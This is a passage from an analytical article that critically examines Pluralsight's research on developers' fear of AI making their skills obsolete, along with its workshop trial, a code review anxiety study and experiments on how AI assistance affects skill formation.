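Hicks words the other claim, about team effectiveness, in two ways. In one place she reports a 25–30% "difference" in effectiveness for teams that invest in a shared learning culture. In another, she connects "every improvement in learning culture alone" to "25–30% gains in effectiveness at the team level". Only "difference" suits a survey of this kind. The phrase "changing nothing else", which she adds to the second version, probably means that the analysis held other answers constant, since no company in the survey had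 to improve its learning culture and leave everything else alone.

It also isn't clear what a 25% gain in effectiveness would be. Team effectiveness here is an opinion, and the percentage depends on how the researchers number the possible answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, moving from 3 to 3.75 is a rise of 25%. If the same answers are numbered from 0 to 4, that move is from 2 to 2.75, a rise of 37.5%. "Every improvement" can't bring a 25% gain either, because a team that starts at 3 out of 5 would reach the top of the scale before completing its third. The claim doesn't mean that teams would produce 25% more working software. To measure that, researchers would have to track teams' output before and after their learning culture improved, and compare it with the output of similar teams whose culture stayed the same.

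## The recommendations, the workshop trial and the reception

The survey could not show that changing a team's culture would make its developers less afraid of AI. That requires making a change and measuring its effect, which the lab did in a small trial at Pluralsight. AI skill threat fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

### What the report recommends

The main advice is to build a learning culture and a sense of belonging. Some of the other suggestions are more specific.

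The report recommends that companies measure the benefits of AI by team and, as Computer Weekly quotes it, "be wary of only measuring individual output". Suppose a developer uses an assistant to write twice as much code, and three colleagues spend their afternoons reviewing it. The developer's figures improve, but the team may finish no more than before. Individual figures also give people a reason to compete with each other.

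Another suggestion is pair programming with AI-written code, in which two developers work on the code together. Even if this didn't ease anyone's fears, a junior developer could learn from seeing how a senior one decides which AI suggestions to keep, and how they test and rework them.

After the trial, Pluralsight also advised companies to give whole teams access to AI tools and to state which tools developers may use, which security practices apply and which decisions teams can make themselves. Developers can then experiment without worrying about breaking a rule.

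Some of this advice is sensible whether or not culture causes the fear, since any company using AI tools needs a security policy. Measuring results by team could ease the fear of unfair judgement. The advice does little for developers who will simply miss writing code.

### The questionnaire and the pre-mortem

The lab's free toolkit consists of a questionnaire, a workshop called a pre-mortem, and a "Learnathon", which is a version of a hackathon that gives developers working time to learn AI tools.

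The questionnaire produces scores for AI use, opinions of AI's quality, AI skill threat, learning culture and belonging. Pluralsight's sample questions about AI skill threat cover job security as well as obsolete skills, so that score may mix two worries.

Teams answer the questionnaire before and after an activity, which Pluralsight's *AI Toolkit Assessment* compares to timing a one-mile run before and after a month or two of training. Unlike a stopwatch reading, questionnaire answers can depend on how people feel about the facilitator, and those who have just spent an hour and a half with a friendly one may answer more generously. Pluralsight also tells companies to use the questionnaire to "demonstrate the positive impact" of the workshops, which assumes the impact will be positive.

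The pre-mortem reverses a familiar meeting. In a post-mortem, a software team works out why something failed. In a pre-mortem, the team imagines that a project has failed and works back to the causes in order to prevent them. Developer Success Lab's *Beyond Surviving* sets out five steps, which take 90 to 120 minutes:

1. The facilitator explains the method and why the company is using it now (10 minutes).
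2. Participants imagine that a year has passed and the adoption of AI has gone as badly as it could. They write down what has happened as a present fact, such as "Novice developers aren't learning how to think deeply about solutions". The facilitator groups these notes by theme, and everyone votes for three groups (20 minutes).
3. Participants split up to discuss the three groups with the most votes. They list what people did, or failed to do, that led to each outcome, and report back (20 minutes).
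4. Everyone suggests ways to prevent these causes. Each person chooses one action for themselves, and the whole group agrees on two or three that are within its control (20 minutes).
5. The group decides where to record the actions, who is responsible for them, and when to meet again to check progress (20 minutes).

Some causes will be beyond the team's control. The lab's example is a coding bootcamp whose students get their certificates by having AI do the work. The team can still add a live coding exercise to its job interviews.

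This workshop could reduce fear by showing people that their colleagues share their worries. The actions they choose may also reduce it by making the bad outcomes less likely, but that would take much longer than one meeting.

### What happened in the trial

Pluralsight published the results in March 2024. The researchers had offered the workshop to engineering leaders through the messaging service Slack, and three teams with 32 people in total took part. Four more teams were interested but couldn't fit it into their end-of-year schedules. Each team had one 90-minute session and answered the questionnaire before and after it. There was no control group.

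AI skill threat fell, but Pluralsight doesn't say by how much. Learning culture rose by 0.27 points and belonging by 0.44, from scores already near the top of the scale. Pluralsight gives neither the length of the scale nor the starting scores, so it is hard to know how much these gains matter. It also doesn't say whether either gain was statistically significant.

The participants' fears fell into five themes:

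- AI tools would add bugs and complexity, making the work harder and the product worse.
- People would exaggerate what the tools could do, leading to unrealistic expectations and job losses.
- Coding would end as a valuable and creative craft.
- Uneven access and unclear guidance would stop developers from adopting the tools successfully.
- Developers didn't know which new skills they would need, and felt that their careers and identities were under threat.

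Several of these are predictions about the tools or the company and could turn out to be correct. A workshop can help with them if it leads to better testing or clearer rules, but the improvement would come from what the company did afterwards.

About 44% of the trial's participants said that neither they nor their teammates used AI tools. Among those who did, 85% used them to generate code, 77% to research or learn, and 54% to debug or test. The trial was small, and these last three percentages are consistent with a group of only 13 people.

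### Three explanations for the weak result

Pluralsight says the fall in AI skill threat was not statistically significant because the sample was small. If the changes in people's scores between the two questionnaires had a standard deviation of one point, the average would have to fall by about 0.36 points to be statistically significant with 32 people. With 320 people, a fall of 0.11 points would be enough.

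The trial of 32 people was too small to show whether the workshop works. A larger trial should find a similar fall that is unlikely to be chance if the workshop works, and a change close to zero if it does nothing. Pluralsight nevertheless writes that the result "highlights that discussing anxieties can decrease developers' fears". The trial doesn't show this, because the fall was not statistically significant and there was no control group.

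Pluralsight also says that learning culture and belonging had little room to rise. If so, teams that start with low scores should gain more. But their scores would probably rise somewhat even without a workshop, because an unusually low score is partly bad luck and the next one tends to be closer to average. A larger trial would therefore need to compare low-scoring teams that had the workshop with similar teams that didn't. The high starting scores may have affected AI skill threat too. If the survey's findings apply to the teams in the trial, they started with less fear than most.

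The third explanation is an "early spike", a temporary rise in anxiety when people first discuss something they have been avoiding. Pluralsight says this is normal and more common on teams that haven't talked about their fears before. It predicts that anxiety will rise just after the workshop and later drop below its starting level. Average anxiety fell in this trial, so a spike in some participants' scores could only have made the fall smaller.

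A fair test needs a time limit on the early spike in anxiety. Otherwise, researchers could count a fall in anxiety as success and a rise as progress towards it. They could specify in advance that anxiety should be below its starting level after, for example, two months, and ask the same people again then. They could also randomly choose which teams have the workshop first and use the others as a control group.

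### The claim of 40–50% reductions

On her consultancy's website, Hicks now claims that evidence-backed behavioral interventions can reduce both AI skill threat and code review anxiety by 40–50%. She cites the 2023 survey and her 2024 study with Lee on code review anxiety.

The survey didn't include an intervention, so it can't support a claim about the effect of interventions. The upper end of the range may come from the survey's comparison of cultures, where the rate of AI skill threat was 49% lower in thriving cultures than in contest cultures.

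The code review study did test an intervention, but for code review anxiety rather than AI skill threat. Before a team accepts new code, a colleague usually reads it and asks for changes. Code review anxiety is the fear of being judged while giving or receiving such a review, and it can lead developers to put reviews off or approve code they have barely read.

Lee and Hicks published their workshop trial in *Empirical Software Engineering* as *Understanding and effectively mitigating code review anxiety* (2024). The trial had 59 developers with code review anxiety (Lee, *Using Clinical Science to Tackle Code Review Anxiety*, conference slides, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned them to a single workshop or a waiting list (Lee, Hicks and Foster-Marks, *Understanding and Mitigating Code Review Anxiety*, lab summary, 2024).

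Lee led the workshops herself. She explained in *Code review anxiety*, a Changelog podcast interview, that she taught people to calm the physical symptoms of anxiety and then question the thoughts behind it. A developer who thinks "she regrets hiring me" after a reviewer finds a mistake might ask whether there is any evidence for this, or what they would say to a friend who thought it. The last step was to take part in reviews instead of avoiding them.

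Anxiety fell more in the workshop group than in the waiting-list group, while self-compassion and confidence in managing anxiety rose more. This is much better evidence than the pre-mortem trial, because ordinary ups and downs in anxiety should affect both groups alike. The comparison doesn't show which part of the workshop helped. Lee quotes one participant who especially valued being in a Zoom room with other anxious developers, so meeting them may have helped as well as the techniques.

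Lee's slides don't give the reduction as a percentage. Hicks does give a percentage for this study elsewhere on her site, but for a different finding. She says code review anxiety "drives a 40% increase" in avoidance of technical problem-solving.

The lab has good evidence that a workshop can reduce code review anxiety, but for AI skill threat it has only the inconclusive pre-mortem trial. Hicks warns potential clients that "our numbers went up for the week after we rolled it out" isn't real causal understanding, and her claim about AI skill threat should meet the same standard.

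### Whether the fear is only a matter of culture

The code review result may also not carry over because Lee's workshop treats anxious thoughts as exaggerations. That is usually true of a developer's fear that one mistake will end their career, but a developer who thinks that AI will soon do most of their present work may be right. A kinder team doesn't change the fact that AI can already complete some programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

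AI may also affect how well developers learn new skills. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. They randomly assigned half of the programmers to work with an AI assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could write the full solution on request. Everyone could search the web and had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI.

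The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of about 15 percentage points, though Shen and Tamkin report it as 17%. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, summarizes the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group was about two minutes faster, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions. One possible reason is that participants without AI got more practice, since they typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI.

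Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. Participants without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the participants by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
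| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on it repeatedly to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

People who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts might have learned more anyway. Anthropic acknowledges that this part of the study doesn't establish cause and effect.

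Other trials have had mixed results, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). In one trial with 211 people, access to AI raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was still there a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help harmed later performance without AI, especially among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

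This evidence shows that some ways of using AI may stop people from learning the skills they need next. It doesn't show that developers' existing skills are becoming obsolete, which is what AI skill threat is about. Culture could still influence how developers use AI. Shen and Tamkin told all their participants to work as fast as possible, and developers under similar pressure at work have a good reason to paste in the AI's answer. But a friendly team would probably also learn little if it left all its coding to AI.

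### Hicks's later work

Hicks still writes about developers' fears about AI, but she now also warns that junior developers who never learned to debug because AI did it for them will be mid-level developers in three years.

Hicks's response includes Learning-Opportunities, a free add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a developer finishes a substantial piece of design work, the add-on offers an optional 10-to-15-minute exercise about their own project. The exercises use three established learning techniques: predicting an answer before seeing it, recalling material from memory, and returning to it after a delay. Several hundred engineers are trying the add-on, and Hicks is interviewing some of them.

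The closest match to the add-on in Shen and Tamkin's experiment is the group that had AI write the code and then asked questions about it. That group had the highest scores but only two members, so it is weak evidence that the add-on will work. Hicks calls the add-on a "speculative design exercise", which seems about right.

In her book *The Psychology of Software Teams*, Hicks draws on data from more than 15,000 developers to make the broader case for investing in developers' psychology. She argues that innovation comes more from people learning from one another than from solitary talent.

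### Reception and commercial interest

The lab produced some of the report's publicity itself. The DEVOPSdigest article on AI skill threat refers to the lab's researchers as "we", and LeadDev's *New Developer* advertises a workshop in which the toolkit's creators teach engineering leaders to use it. Computer Weekly covered the recommendations independently, though it overstated how common the fear was.

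Hicks's website includes general praise for her work from James Governor, a co-founder of the analyst firm RedMonk, and Eli Israel, a managing partner at the research company Gartner. Neither mentions this study.

After reading Hicks's announcement, the blogger Tanglao objected that learning to code effectively with AI takes time and money that many developers from minorities don't have. The Learnathon partly addresses this by using working hours, but only for people whose employers agree to hold one.

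*Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites the code review study as work on the social side of reviewing and repeats its finding that a single session reduced anxiety. The paper is about code review, so it doesn't test the idea of AI skill threat. Sciety, a website that gathers public reviews of preprints, shows none for *The New Developer*.

Pluralsight's commercial interest is easiest to see in its later article of advice about the questionnaire, which ends by promoting the company's AI courses. Pluralsight suggests training employees who don't trust AI to write better prompts, and training those who trust it too much in ethics, critical thinking and problem-solving. The advice about distrust fits poorly with Hicks's view that developers who give AI-written code low ratings may have noticed real faults.

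Hicks now has her own commercial interest, since her consultancy sells the design of interventions like those in the 40–50% claim. However, Pluralsight published the trial's non-significant result, which a company concerned only with sales could have withheld. The lab also released the workshop script for free under a licence that lets anyone adapt it, and Hicks offers her questionnaires for free, so researchers with no commercial interest can repeat the trial with a control group.
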